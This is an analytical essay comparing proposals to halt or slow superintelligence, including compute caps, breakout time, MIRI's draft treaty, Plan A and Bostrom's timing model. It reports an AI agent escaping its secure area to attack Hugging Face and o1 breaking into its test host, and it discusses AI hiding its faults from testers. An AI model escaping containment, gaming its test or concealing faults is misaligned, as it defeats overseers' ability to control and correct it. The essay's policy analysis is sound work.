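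This is remarkable coming from OpenAI, and it resembles Aguirre's adjustable compute caps, since a limit would rise only after someone had shown that the next step was safe. It differs in what happens to a company that cheats and in who decides, since companies would set these limits themselves and could raise them without any government's agreement. The use of perplexity as the measure is also disputed. Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

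A voluntary agreement could still help. If the leading companies had already accepted a limit, a legislature could make it binding with much less opposition, and the companies might support the law because it would hold their rivals to the same terms. But the agreement could also give politicians an excuse to do nothing. Casar rejects voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk, saying that no other industry works that way.

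### Which of these count

The table sorts the main events since publication, including the US-China talks, by whether they belong to Phase 0 or to Aguirre's four measures and the steps leading to them.

| Event | Phase 0 measure? | Step in closing the Gates? |
|---|---|---|
| British lawmakers' campaign statement | No, it asks for regulation without a ban | No |
| British kill-switch amendment | No, it leaves development alone | No, though it overlaps with his wish for a way to order a halt |
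| British superintelligence bill | Yes, if Parliament passed it | Yes for superintelligence, less clearly for AGI |
| American superintelligence bill | Yes, if Congress passed it | Yes for both, with a permanent ban where Aguirre leaves the choice open |
| OpenAI's pauses | No | No, though they show that a pause is practical |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal | No | No, unless governments adopted and enforced the limits |
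| US–China dialogue on AI | No, at most preparation for Phase 1 | Only as groundwork for a treaty |

The last row needs some explanation. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in September 2026 to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Trump now calls AI in general "super intelligence", so the name of the talks doesn't mean that the two governments discussed stopping superintelligence. The White House announced no limits on development. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that officials still hadn't made clear which incidents would trigger a warning.

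Every "yes" in the table depends on a bill that is unlikely to pass. More than two years after A Narrow Path appeared, no country has adopted a compute cap or a binding halt on superintelligence.

### Slow for two years, or fast after a shock?

The more pessimistic reading of this record is that the plans have already used up much of their spare time. ControlAI hoped countries would adopt measures "immediately", but the best available bill was only introduced 23 months later, against the government's wishes. Two years of campaigning, a public statement with tens of thousands of signatures and warnings from the companies' own leaders have produced no binding halt, so there is little reason to expect one in the third year.

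On the other reading, two quiet years are weak evidence about what comes next, because governments often do nothing for a long time and then act all at once. From 1958, American and Soviet negotiators discussed a nuclear test ban without success. The Cuban missile crisis came in October 1962, and a year later a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water was in force. The final round of negotiation took less than two weeks. Industry doesn't always prevent governments from acting quickly, either. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in May 1985, and by September 1987 governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited chemicals that companies were selling at a profit.

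Both agreements had advantages that an AI halt might lack. The test-ban negotiators succeeded quickly by leaving out underground tests, for which they couldn't agree on inspections. A halt on superintelligence would need inspections to find hidden projects. The chemical companies expected to sell substitutes, and the Montreal Protocol gave them years to switch. AI developers would be in a similar position if they believed Aguirre's argument that companies could prosper by selling Tool AI.

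In both cases, officials had also spent years preparing before the shock came. Negotiators had already learned from the test-ban talks which points were negotiable, and governments had signed a general treaty on protecting the ozone layer two months before scientists reported the hole. The value of such preparation is probably the best argument for the Direct Institutional Plan, since a draft bill and a hundred lawmakers who already understand it may achieve nothing in an ordinary year but a great deal in the month after a disaster.

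AI has already had one moderate shock. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent it was testing had escaped its secure area and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the end of that month, members of both American parties had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. Within about seven weeks of the disclosure, Sanders had announced his bill and Sobel had introduced his. In September, potential presidential candidates rushed to release AI plans, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered faster work on a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

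The speed supports the second reading, but the measures that governments themselves took up after the shock were narrower than a halt. The White House wanted a channel for reporting incidents, the British government was looking at targeted security measures, and California sped up an existing law. An escaped agent makes people want better ways to catch escaped agents, but it doesn't obviously make them want to forbid a more powerful system that nobody has built yet. A disaster might create the necessary will, as Aguirre expects, but only if it convinces governments that the problem is development itself and not just one company's security.

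A worse accident might prompt governments to act. If one happened in 2027 and they responded within a year, their measures could still be in force before most of ControlAI's window. But they would be relying on an accident bad enough to change policy, early enough to matter, and small enough for the world to recover.

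## Could limits on computing hold for twenty years?

Both plans rely on limiting compute because inspectors can count it. But a fixed limit weakens every year, even if nobody breaks it, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute and chip makers keep selling compute more cheaply.

Besides the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on total compute, Aguirre would start with a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on how fast a system runs. By his conversion, a system running that fast would need about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Both training and running a model count toward the total, so a system working on one long task at the maximum speed would use up the allowance in less than four months.

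Aguirre calls both limits adjustable and explains why in a footnote to his policy chapter. He cites a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable AI, he writes, a computation limit "would not be a useful one for very long". He also notes that the price of a given level of computing performance falls about 30% a year, and worries that the hardware needed for powerful AI could become "uncomfortably small".

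### What the trends would do to a fixed cap

If methods improve by a factor of r each year, then after t years a fixed cap allows as much ability as a cap rᵗ times higher would have allowed at the start. The first two rows of the table give this multiple, and the last row gives how many times cheaper the same computing performance becomes.

| Trend | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
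|---|---|---|---|
| Methods improve 2.5 times a year (Aguirre's figure) | 98 | 9,500 | 91 million |
| Methods improve 6 times a year | 7,800 | 60 million | 3.7 quadrillion |
| Hardware costs 30% less each year | 6 | 35 | 1,250 |

Better methods weaken the cap because they let a developer who obeys it build a stronger system. Cheaper chips make the cap harder to enforce, though they don't change the number of operations in a training run. Aguirre put the price of the smallest cluster that would need his remote governor's permission, built from the newest Nvidia chips, at about $5 million in 2025. If that price fell 30% a year, the cluster would cost about $140,000 after ten years, which a small company could afford, and $4,000 after twenty, which some people pay for a home computer.

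His hardware figure may be a little high. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses an estimate that computing performance per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year, or 14-fold in ten years and 190-fold in twenty. Barnett works at MIRI, the institute behind the treaty proposal that would also restrict AI research. The difference between these figures matters less than how fast methods improve, which is a much higher and much less certain rate.

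The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, and Google DeepMind. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of ability. They then modelled a system's score as

C = k ln F + b,

where F is its training compute, k is how much ability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, which gave an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

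The result depends heavily on k. Estimates from two generations of Meta's models were 4 and 20 times a year, and the full range is 1 to 50. If k is 1, methods don't improve and the cap never weakens, while if k is 50, a fixed cap would allow 2,500 times more effective compute after two years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of 3 to 60.

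### Why nobody can simply extend the trend

If methods became 2.5 times more efficient each year for twenty years, a result that once took 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 10¹⁹, or three hours on a single H100. This conclusion is strange enough to cast doubt on the calculation, and there are several reasons to think limits on computing would erode more slowly.

One reason is that many past improvements helped most at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* observes this of many advances in the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, has an advantage over the older design that grows with the amount of compute. Ho and colleagues likewise warn that compute needs might fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹. The erosion calculation concerns ever smaller amounts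 of compute, where such improvements help less.

Some gains also can't be repeated. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the Chinchilla findings, which Miotti cited, as correcting a single mistake. Researchers may find other mistakes to correct, but nobody can be sure they will keep finding them regularly.

The halt would also slow research if it took away large experiments. To test by how much, Barnett's 2025 paper catalogued 36 improvements that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek used in training their open models, and estimated the compute used in the original experiments. Excluding improvements that needed almost none, the compute per improvement grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year, which suggests that finding new ideas takes more and more compute.

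Even so, about half of the 36 would have been possible if nobody had been allowed more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, or more than eight H100s. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are "unlikely to dramatically slow" progress in methods. The true compute use was probably higher, because the papers leave out failed experiments and later tests at full scale. But researchers short of compute would use it more carefully. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly concludes that some advances don't depend on compute and would continue even if the world's supply suddenly stopped growing.

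Aguirre's caps would interfere with research even less than the ones Barnett tested, because they apply to each model rather than each laboratory and start at 10²⁷ FLOP. If the trend in Barnett's data continued, the typical improvement in 2028 would need about 10²⁴ FLOP of experiments, a thousandth of that limit, so researchers could carry on as before.

Slowing the trend would therefore require governments to restrict the research itself. Barnett's 2026 paper says any halt longer than a few months would probably require some such restrictions. It suggests governments could keep track of researchers and interview them regularly, since few people can advance the most capable AI. Barnett expects this to work much less well once AI can do the research.

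A fixed cap would weaken by a factor of 100 in twenty years if methods improved by about 26% a year, and by a factor of ten if they improved by 12% a year. Aguirre's figure of 2.5 times a year is a 150% improvement. A halt might slow improvement to either of the lower rates if it closed most of the laboratories that now look for better methods, but nobody has tried it, and Aguirre's plan would leave those laboratories open.

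### What Anthropic's disclosure means for a 10²⁷ cap

Companies usually keep the compute behind their models secret, but Anthropic released some figures in December 2026. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He also wrote that public estimates had usually been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed more than extra compute to recent gains in ability.

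According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss capable models, and that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic accepted that number as a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California AI safety law. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵, although McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors'.

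Aguirre evidently set his cap at 10²⁷ FLOP to leave existing systems alone and stop the next large step. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models used no more than a tenth of that, so the cap wouldn't have prevented the advances they made. If the yearly improvement since March 2025 has been between 2.5 and 6 times, the cap would have had to fall to between 4 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP by December 2026 to stay as strict as it was then.

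The cap might still stop the next step up in size. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Nesov guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0, and 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a bigger model whose training Anthropic has put off until January 2027. If those guesses are right, Aguirre's cap would block the bigger model but not smaller models that later reach the same level with better methods.

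Aguirre's method of counting also makes the cap stricter than it looks. In the essay's appendixes, a model's total includes the compute used to prepare its data, adjust it after training, and train any larger model whose outputs it learned from. If a company spent 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP training a small model on text written by a model that took 3 × 10²⁶, it might report 5 × 10²⁵, but Aguirre would count 3.5 × 10²⁶.

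That is still only about a third of the cap, so the fuller count wouldn't have stopped such a model. But the total would grow with each generation that learned from the outputs of the one before. If each took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the tenth would reach the cap. Counting this way partly corrects for progress, because a developer couldn't escape the limit by using large models to teach small ones. It doesn't correct for better methods that researchers think of themselves, since human thought adds no FLOP to the total.

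Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training, according to a clarification that backslashN cites. It isn't clear whether the figure also includes computing used for larger models that helped teach the released ones, so the released models' totals under Aguirre's rules could be higher.

### Lowering the caps

Aguirre would let the international agency lower the limit as algorithms improve. If algorithms became 2.5 times as efficient each year, the agency would have to cut the limit by 60% a year to keep it equally strict. A limit that started at 10²⁷ FLOP would fall to 10²⁵ after about five years and to 10²³, about a third of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, after about ten. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, the limit would reach 10²⁵ in about two and a half years and 10²³ in about five.

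In principle, lowering the cap doesn't take away useful abilities, because a developer with the latest methods could do as much under the new cap as under the old one. But developers would be at different stages, and those without the best methods would lose the most.

The agency would need to know how good the best methods are, including the secret ones. Anthropic's disclosure shows that an agency relying on public estimates would have overestimated how much compute the leading models needed and set the cap too high. Aguirre's first measure, compulsory reporting of compute, would help a great deal, because the agency could compare each company's totals with its models' abilities. The statistical method of Ho and colleagues could also provide a warning. In simulations, it usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months, but it also raised false alarms 38% of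 the time on average, so the agency couldn't cut the cap automatically after every alarm.

Governments would also have to agree to each cut. Yearly negotiations between Washington and Beijing could easily fall behind, but the Montreal Protocol on ozone offers a better model. If its members can't reach consensus, they can speed up the phase-out of chemicals already on its list by a two-thirds vote, and the decision binds every member without new ratification. An AI treaty could go further and lower the cap each year unless members voted to hold it steady, so a deadlock would leave the limit too strict instead of too loose.

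The harder problem is that a lower cap would cover many more organisations. Aguirre says an advantage of his plan is that it affects only a few large companies and fairly large clusters, which is true at 10²⁷ FLOP and probably still true at 10²⁵. But about forty H100s could do 10²³ FLOP in a month, and many universities and small firms have that many. Aguirre acknowledges that faster hardware would bring ever smaller clusters under the rules, and possibly single chips. On his figures, governments would be supervising thousands of organisations instead of a handful at some point between the fifth and tenth years. With sixfold progress, that would begin in the third year.

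Adjustable caps are therefore a reasonable answer for about the first five years, but a much weaker one for twenty. MIRI's draft treaty starts with considerably lower limits, so dangerous systems would take longer to fit under them, but this only delays the problem unless research slows too.

### Limiting data centres

Miotti's other limit, on the size of each data centre, is meant to lengthen the breakout time, but better methods shorten it as quickly as they weaken a cap. If a forbidden run would take ten years at first, methods that improve 2.5-fold a year would cut the run to one year after two and a half years. If they improved sixfold a year, that would take about fifteen months.

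Governments could restore the margin by shrinking the permitted data centres, but those data centres also run AI tools for hospitals, businesses and everyone else. Both plans promise that people will keep using powerful tools, so governments following them can't shrink the data centres very far.

Aguirre relies on the remote governor, rather than size alone, for a long breakout time. A cluster big enough to run one system at his speed limit could finish a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about four months. A size limit needs only inspectors and can start sooner than the governor, so the two work better together.

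The nuclear precedent, the 2015 agreement with Iran, was meant to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb, a much shorter period than Miotti's ten years. *AI breakout time*, an essay posted shortly before the US–China summit of September 2026, proposes two to three years for AI. It argues that institutions need about a year to respond, and that the true figure might be only one year when the estimate is three.

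The essay measures breakout from the most capable AI that the rules allow, rather than from scratch. This is more realistic because existing models help researchers build their successors, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous level can take less time than the fifth before it. The essay concludes that the starting point matters as much as the number of chips, and suggests destroying the most advanced existing models, including GPT-6.

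Barnett's 2026 paper shows why limits on computing would be difficult to maintain for twenty years. A leading open model takes up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and a government might be unable to prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Training a dangerous model may take 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The later a halt begins, the less a limit on data centres can protect people, because existing models will already have shortened the breakout time.

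The essay also expects that a robust pause would forbid further research on efficiency. Breakout time is a good way to set limits and measure how quickly they are weakening, but it doesn't stop them from weakening.

### Banning kinds of system

A Narrow Path would prohibit AI that improves AI, AI that can escape, and AI whose abilities developers can't state in advance, no matter how little compute a system uses. Aguirre similarly says in a footnote that it would be wise to forbid systems that replicate themselves, deliberately deceive, escape or improve themselves without people.

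An early test case for the ban on escape came in 2024, when OpenAI gave its o1 model a computer-security puzzle that turned out to be broken. The model got into the system that hosted the puzzle and started a new copy of the puzzle that it could solve. Miotti concedes that the model broke through only one layer of its confinement and that people dispute whether this was an escape. But the model was far below any cap that Aguirre proposes, and a rule about behaviour would at least have required someone to investigate.

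The rule against AI improving AI affects the calculation most directly, because it could slow the improvement of methods. McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI takes on more algorithm research, even if training runs stay the same size. Keeping AI out of that research would prevent the worst case, in which methods improve by a larger factor each year.

The rule wouldn't bring the factor down to anywhere close to 12 or 26% a year. Miotti deliberately leaves people free to improve AI themselves, and they were already doing so quickly before AI gave them much help. Barnett's 2025 paper uses an estimate, from work published in 2024, that these improvements multiply effective compute by about three each year. At that rate, a fixed cap would allow about 59,000 times more effective compute after ten years. The rule therefore needs to be paired with limits on human research, which neither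 Miotti's prohibitions nor Aguirre's four measures include.

### Testing AI against people

Miotti's comparison of AI with human remote workers deals with the arithmetic better than any other measure in the two plans because it measures results, not compute. Better algorithms can't make it obsolete, and neither can letting a model compute for longer before it answers, which Miotti admits is poorly captured by limits on training compute.

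Governments would first have to turn the idea into a standard. It would need a fixed set of real jobs, a limit on the compute the AI may use for each, and the number of jobs on which it must beat people. Testers should compare the AI with people working without AI, or with a record of how such people once performed. Remote workers now use AI themselves, so if testers hired whoever was available, the human score would rise with each new model and the AI might never pass it.

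Timing is a more serious weakness, because nobody can test a model before it exists. If the first test comes after training has finished, the dangerous model may already be on a company's computers, where a few chips are enough to run it. Testers could reduce this risk by testing models repeatedly during training and stopping the run when a model gets close to human level. Regulators would have to judge how close is too close, and a model that improved suddenly between two tests could pass the limit before anyone stopped the run.

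## Would a shorter or an open-ended delay fit the same premises better?

A ban that becomes harder to enforce every year might work better if it were shorter, or if governments made it much stricter from the start. Two groups that also expect superintelligence soon have each proposed one of these alternatives. Kokotajlo and his colleagues want a slowdown of about ten years. MIRI, whose draft treaty would restrict AI research as well as compute, wants a halt that could last for decades. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that even ten years would usually be too long for people alive today.

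### Plan A: about ten years

In July 2026 Kokotajlo and five co-authors published Plan A, a year-by-year story of how governments could handle superintelligence well. They announced it in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Kokotajlo explained the deal to Luisa Rodriguez in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded the same month. It has four principles:

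- **Buy time:** governments prohibit the fast cycle in which AI automates AI research.
- **Publish the research:** companies disclose how they train their systems, but keep customers' conversations and the trained models private.
- **Spread the technology:** several companies in several countries reach about the same level.
- **Keep progress reversible:** if the deal collapses, governments destroy the data centres built since it began. Each side could hold a kill switch for the other's chips, or the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the rival could destroy the sites with less risk of war.

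The last principle deals with a danger of any long slowdown that lets companies keep buying chips. If they started racing again after several years, they might have ten or a hundred times as much compute as before, and AI would improve even faster than if nobody had slowed down.

In *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes how the decade would be used. In the early 2030s, companies would train stronger AI under a limit that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, they would stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and that AI would then do most of the safety research.

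At first the companies would confine the systems to guarded data centres, with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI from rival companies would watch for suspicious behaviour. Meanwhile, researchers would try to make the systems honest, using better training data and tools for inspecting a model's internals. Once they trusted the systems, they would set vast numbers of them to work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Ideally, this would lead to a new kind of AI that people could prove safe.

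Around 2040, governments would give AI they were certain about the final say over powers such as launching nuclear weapons, while human leaders kept control of ordinary policy. Alexander thinks most of the danger of waiting would then be over, so superintelligence could be delayed until 2100 if the AI advised it.

He gives several reasons for reaching that point within a decade or two. Arms-control treaties tend to collapse, so one that did nothing for fifty years probably wouldn't survive. China might hide about 1.5% of its chips, and the authors calculate that a secret project using them would become dangerous after somewhat more than ten years. Better chips and algorithms would let smaller groups train dangerous AI. The world would also remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

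Kokotajlo argues against a much shorter delay because AI could hide its faults until people could no longer correct them. He thinks even ten years would probably be too short if people did all the research. But he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, could finish in a few years.

The ten-year figure therefore depends on AI doing honest safety research, so Plan A conflicts with the two earlier plans. Aguirre would forbid AI at that level until its developer could guarantee that it was safe, but under Plan A companies would build it first and use it to look for a way to guarantee its safety. A Narrow Path's rule against AI improving AI would probably forbid much of that research too.

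Plan A is a slowdown only compared with a race. It projects that the economy will roughly double every year and that only 8% of Americans will have paid work by 2036–37, with a public dividend replacing wages.

The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening. In Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo defended recommending it even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. His biggest worry is that regulators would approve something dangerous. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt the plan.

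Plan A could also become open-ended, because governments could extend the pause indefinitely if researchers haven't solved alignment by 2040. Governments would then have to maintain the pause when expert-level AI already existed and a thief could run a stolen copy on a few chips. That would be harder than stopping before anyone had built such AI.

### MIRI's draft: possibly decades

MIRI's draft agreement, published in November 2025, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's proposed starting cap. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Some companies had already exceeded the upper limit by 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, but any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility.

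*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives more legal detail. Countries would have 120 days to find their large clusters and move them to declared sites. A new agency could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars if two-thirds of its council agreed. In an emergency, its head could tighten the limits immediately, which would be much quicker than renegotiating a cap, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

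MIRI sets no end date, but suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- Researchers have solved alignment problems successfully for years.
- Experts agree that the methods work on superintelligence.
- Governments have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI.
- A cautious, internationally monitored project would do the development.

MIRI concedes that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. It wants governments to prepare for a longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and leaders could still end the pause early. It also doubts that AI could do the alignment research quickly. Early AGI might be too weak to solve alignment, or might not honestly try, and AI strong enough to solve it would be more dangerous.

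Disagreement about how much safety research AI can reliably do explains most of the difference in length between the delays in Plan A and MIRI's draft. If people have to do the research themselves, a decade is probably too short even by Kokotajlo's estimate. If AI can reliably do most of it, waiting for decades adds risks without much benefit.

MIRI's strict limits also make its own conditions harder to meet. Researchers would have to build their track record on small new models and models from before the halt, and success there might not carry over to superintelligence. The low cap wouldn't stay effective for decades by itself. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as MIRI assumes, they would make up for the thousandfold difference between MIRI's cap and Aguirre's in a little over six years, so the halt depends heavily on restricting research.

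MIRI admits that the agreement might not last long enough. If a secret project came close to success, leaders might have to choose between letting it finish and abandoning the halt to build superintelligence themselves. Kokotajlo prefers Plan A partly for this reason, since legal projects that kept improving could stay ahead of a hidden one. He said he might support a full shutdown instead if it proved easier to agree on and more stable.

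| Plan | Start | Length | Ending condition | Development allowed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Narrow Path | Immediately, through national laws | At least 20 years | None stated; the last phase is powerful AI that people control | Narrow AI, licensed models with predictable abilities, and a joint international laboratory |
| Keep the Future Human | Immediately, with an American pause | No fixed length | Countries agree that they can safely raise the caps | Tool AI below 10²⁷ FLOP; AGI only with safety guarantees |
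| Plan A | A deal in about 2028 or 2029 | About ten years, longer if necessary | Governments are convinced that researchers have solved alignment | Rising abilities, up to the level of top human experts |
| MIRI's draft | As soon as governments agree | Possibly decades | A record of success, expert consensus and strong controls | Existing models, small training runs and approved narrow uses |

### What waiting costs people alive today

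Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. He expects superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing if it goes well. He counts only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations for later work.

He begins with a choice between building it now and never building it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. With superintelligent medicine, everyone could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy whenever

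(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. This startling limit comes mostly from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be today's yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ the rate after a success (1/1,400), p the risk if people launched superintelligence now, and r the continuous rate at which research reduces that risk. The best time to wait is

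t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative. During each extra year of waiting, about 2.5% of people die before they can benefit, while everyone else's risk falls. The two effects balance when the remaining risk reaches (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), and waiting longer than that does more harm than good.

The table applies the formula to several cases. The yearly reductions in risk are relative, so a 10% reduction lowers a 50% risk to 45% after one year.

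| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 2% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No wait | No wait | 1.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 20 years | 14 years | 5 years |
| 95% | 28 years | 15 years | 5 years |
| Remaining risk at which to launch | 54% | 19% | 3% |

A long delay makes sense only when the starting risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate or slow pace. If research is fast, a short delay is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime.

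Miotti's twenty years fits this formula well. He thinks superintelligence built now would kill everyone, and a starting risk of 95% that falls by 5% a year gives a wait of 21 years. But people would then launch with a 32% chance of extinction, which he would reject. Bostrom's reasoning can support a delay as long as Miotti's, but not the same standard for ending it.

The best delay is also longer if people care less about years in the distant future, or if they value an extra decade less when they already have centuries to live. It is shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better, or if powerful AI made the world more dangerous during the delay. Old, sick and poor people generally have more reason to want an early launch than young, comfortable people.

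Falling death rates would make waiting less harmful. Bostrom gives the example of people becoming confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. They might then wait 50 years, with fewer deaths than ten years would bring at today's rates. This supports Aguirre's hope for Tool AI, because medicines from narrow AI would weaken the case for hurrying. Bostrom doubts that such medicines would arrive quickly, since new treatments need clinical trials and then time to reach most people.

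In a more detailed version of the model, Bostrom treats the time before companies can build AGI separately from a pause after they can. He expects safety research to progress fastest at the start of that pause, when researchers can study the system itself and use it in their work. In this version, the best pause often lasts months or a few years, and in some cases it is best to reach AGI quickly so that this faster research can begin.

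MIRI argues for stopping earlier because nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, and because governments would need much more intrusive controls once a dangerous model existed. Bostrom's model of testing assumes that riskier systems fail tests more often. If AI hid its faults, as Kokotajlo fears, it could pass the tests, and the expected burst of progress might not be real. The OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in July 2026 also cast doubt on Bostrom's pause, which requires companies to contain much stronger systems while they study them.

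### Where Aguirre and Bostrom disagree

Aguirre argues that waiting preserves the benefits, while rushing could lose them. This argument gives little weight to the people who die during the wait, so he and Bostrom disagree partly about whose interests count.

If future generations count fully, extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone alive, and a long delay is much easier to justify. Bostrom acknowledges this and cites his 2003 paper, which found that even very long delays could in theory be best if they reduced the risk of extinction. His new argument is strongest for someone who cares only about people who already exist.

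Bostrom and Aguirre also weigh gambles with existing lives differently. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He adjusts his model for this caution and finds somewhat longer waits, but still recommends launching at risks that Aguirre would refuse. Aguirre also wants people to decide together, whereas Bostrom's calculation could support a launch that most people opposed.

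Their other disagreements are about facts, including whether safety research can work. Aguirre thinks controlling superintelligence is close to impossible, which would make the risk nearly 100% and leave research little to improve. If research can't reduce the risk, Bostrom's formula implies that people should never launch when the risk is above 97%, but should launch immediately when it is slightly below that.

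Bostrom and Aguirre may also differ on whether a halt would ever end. People would get the benefits only if they eventually built safe AI, and Bostrom worries that a temporary ban could become permanent. At each launch date, leaders might again be healthy enough to prefer a little more time. Their successors could make the same choice for generations without anyone deciding to give up superintelligence for good. Aguirre would accept permanent restraint if humanity chose it, but he would need to ensure that humanity had made that choice and not just kept postponing the launch.

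### Could long control become authoritarian?

Miotti answered the charge of authoritarianism with his comparison to home-made nuclear weapons. He added on the Future of Life Institute podcast that if people hand out every powerful technology without safeguards, one or two reckless users will eventually ruin things for everyone. He credited governments and scientists on both sides of the Iron Curtain with building a nuclear order that has kept people alive despite its flaws.

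The comparison is a good defence of banning the final product but is less reassuring about enforcement, because universities, hospitals and ordinary companies use AI chips, whereas few people need enriched uranium for their work. MIRI's 16-chip limit would bring many of these chip users under inspection. Governments would also have to monitor thousands or tens of thousands of researchers, partly through whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. MIRI points out that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research, but AI research is much more widespread.

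MIRI accepts that governments could abuse these powers, and suggests narrow legal authority, shared international control and transparency as protection. It still thinks racing is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. Kokotajlo similarly argues for Plan A that if AI improves slowly, a company or president with a six-month lead can't use that lead to take over, and that published training methods would make it harder to build secret loyalties into AI.

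These are good arguments against letting one company or country win a race. They do less to address the danger from the enforcers, who would hold their powers for as long as the halt lasted. Bostrom warns that tight worldwide enforcement could drift toward totalitarian government, while loose enforcement would leave AI development to the countries least willing to cooperate.

The danger would probably grow as better algorithms made forbidden AI possible on home computers. MIRI considers monitoring home computers morally undesirable, but a halt of several decades would need either that monitoring or lasting restrictions on research. A ten-year plan might avoid the most severe forms of both, but only if researchers finished their work on time.

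### Why a treaty might fail

In 2025, one critic looked for ways that A Narrow Path could fail in China. The plan gives national regulators the power to stop projects and dissolve companies, and assumes that they can act independently of politicians, but China's regulators answer to the Communist Party. In November 2020, soon after Jack Ma publicly criticised financial regulators, they halted the share sale of his payments company, Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin.

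The Ant case suggests that Chinese leaders could stop an AI company almost overnight, but that a regulator would struggle to stop a company those leaders wanted to protect. The regulator could yield to pressure in small steps, for example by accepting an incomplete report and then a weak test, until it no longer controlled the company.

Local officials are a separate problem, because Beijing rewards them for growth and investment. During a 2013–2017 national campaign against air pollution, some officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and delayed enforcement to protect local industry. This changed after the central government sent its own inspection teams. Officials who saw an AI company as a source of jobs and prestige might shield it in the same way.

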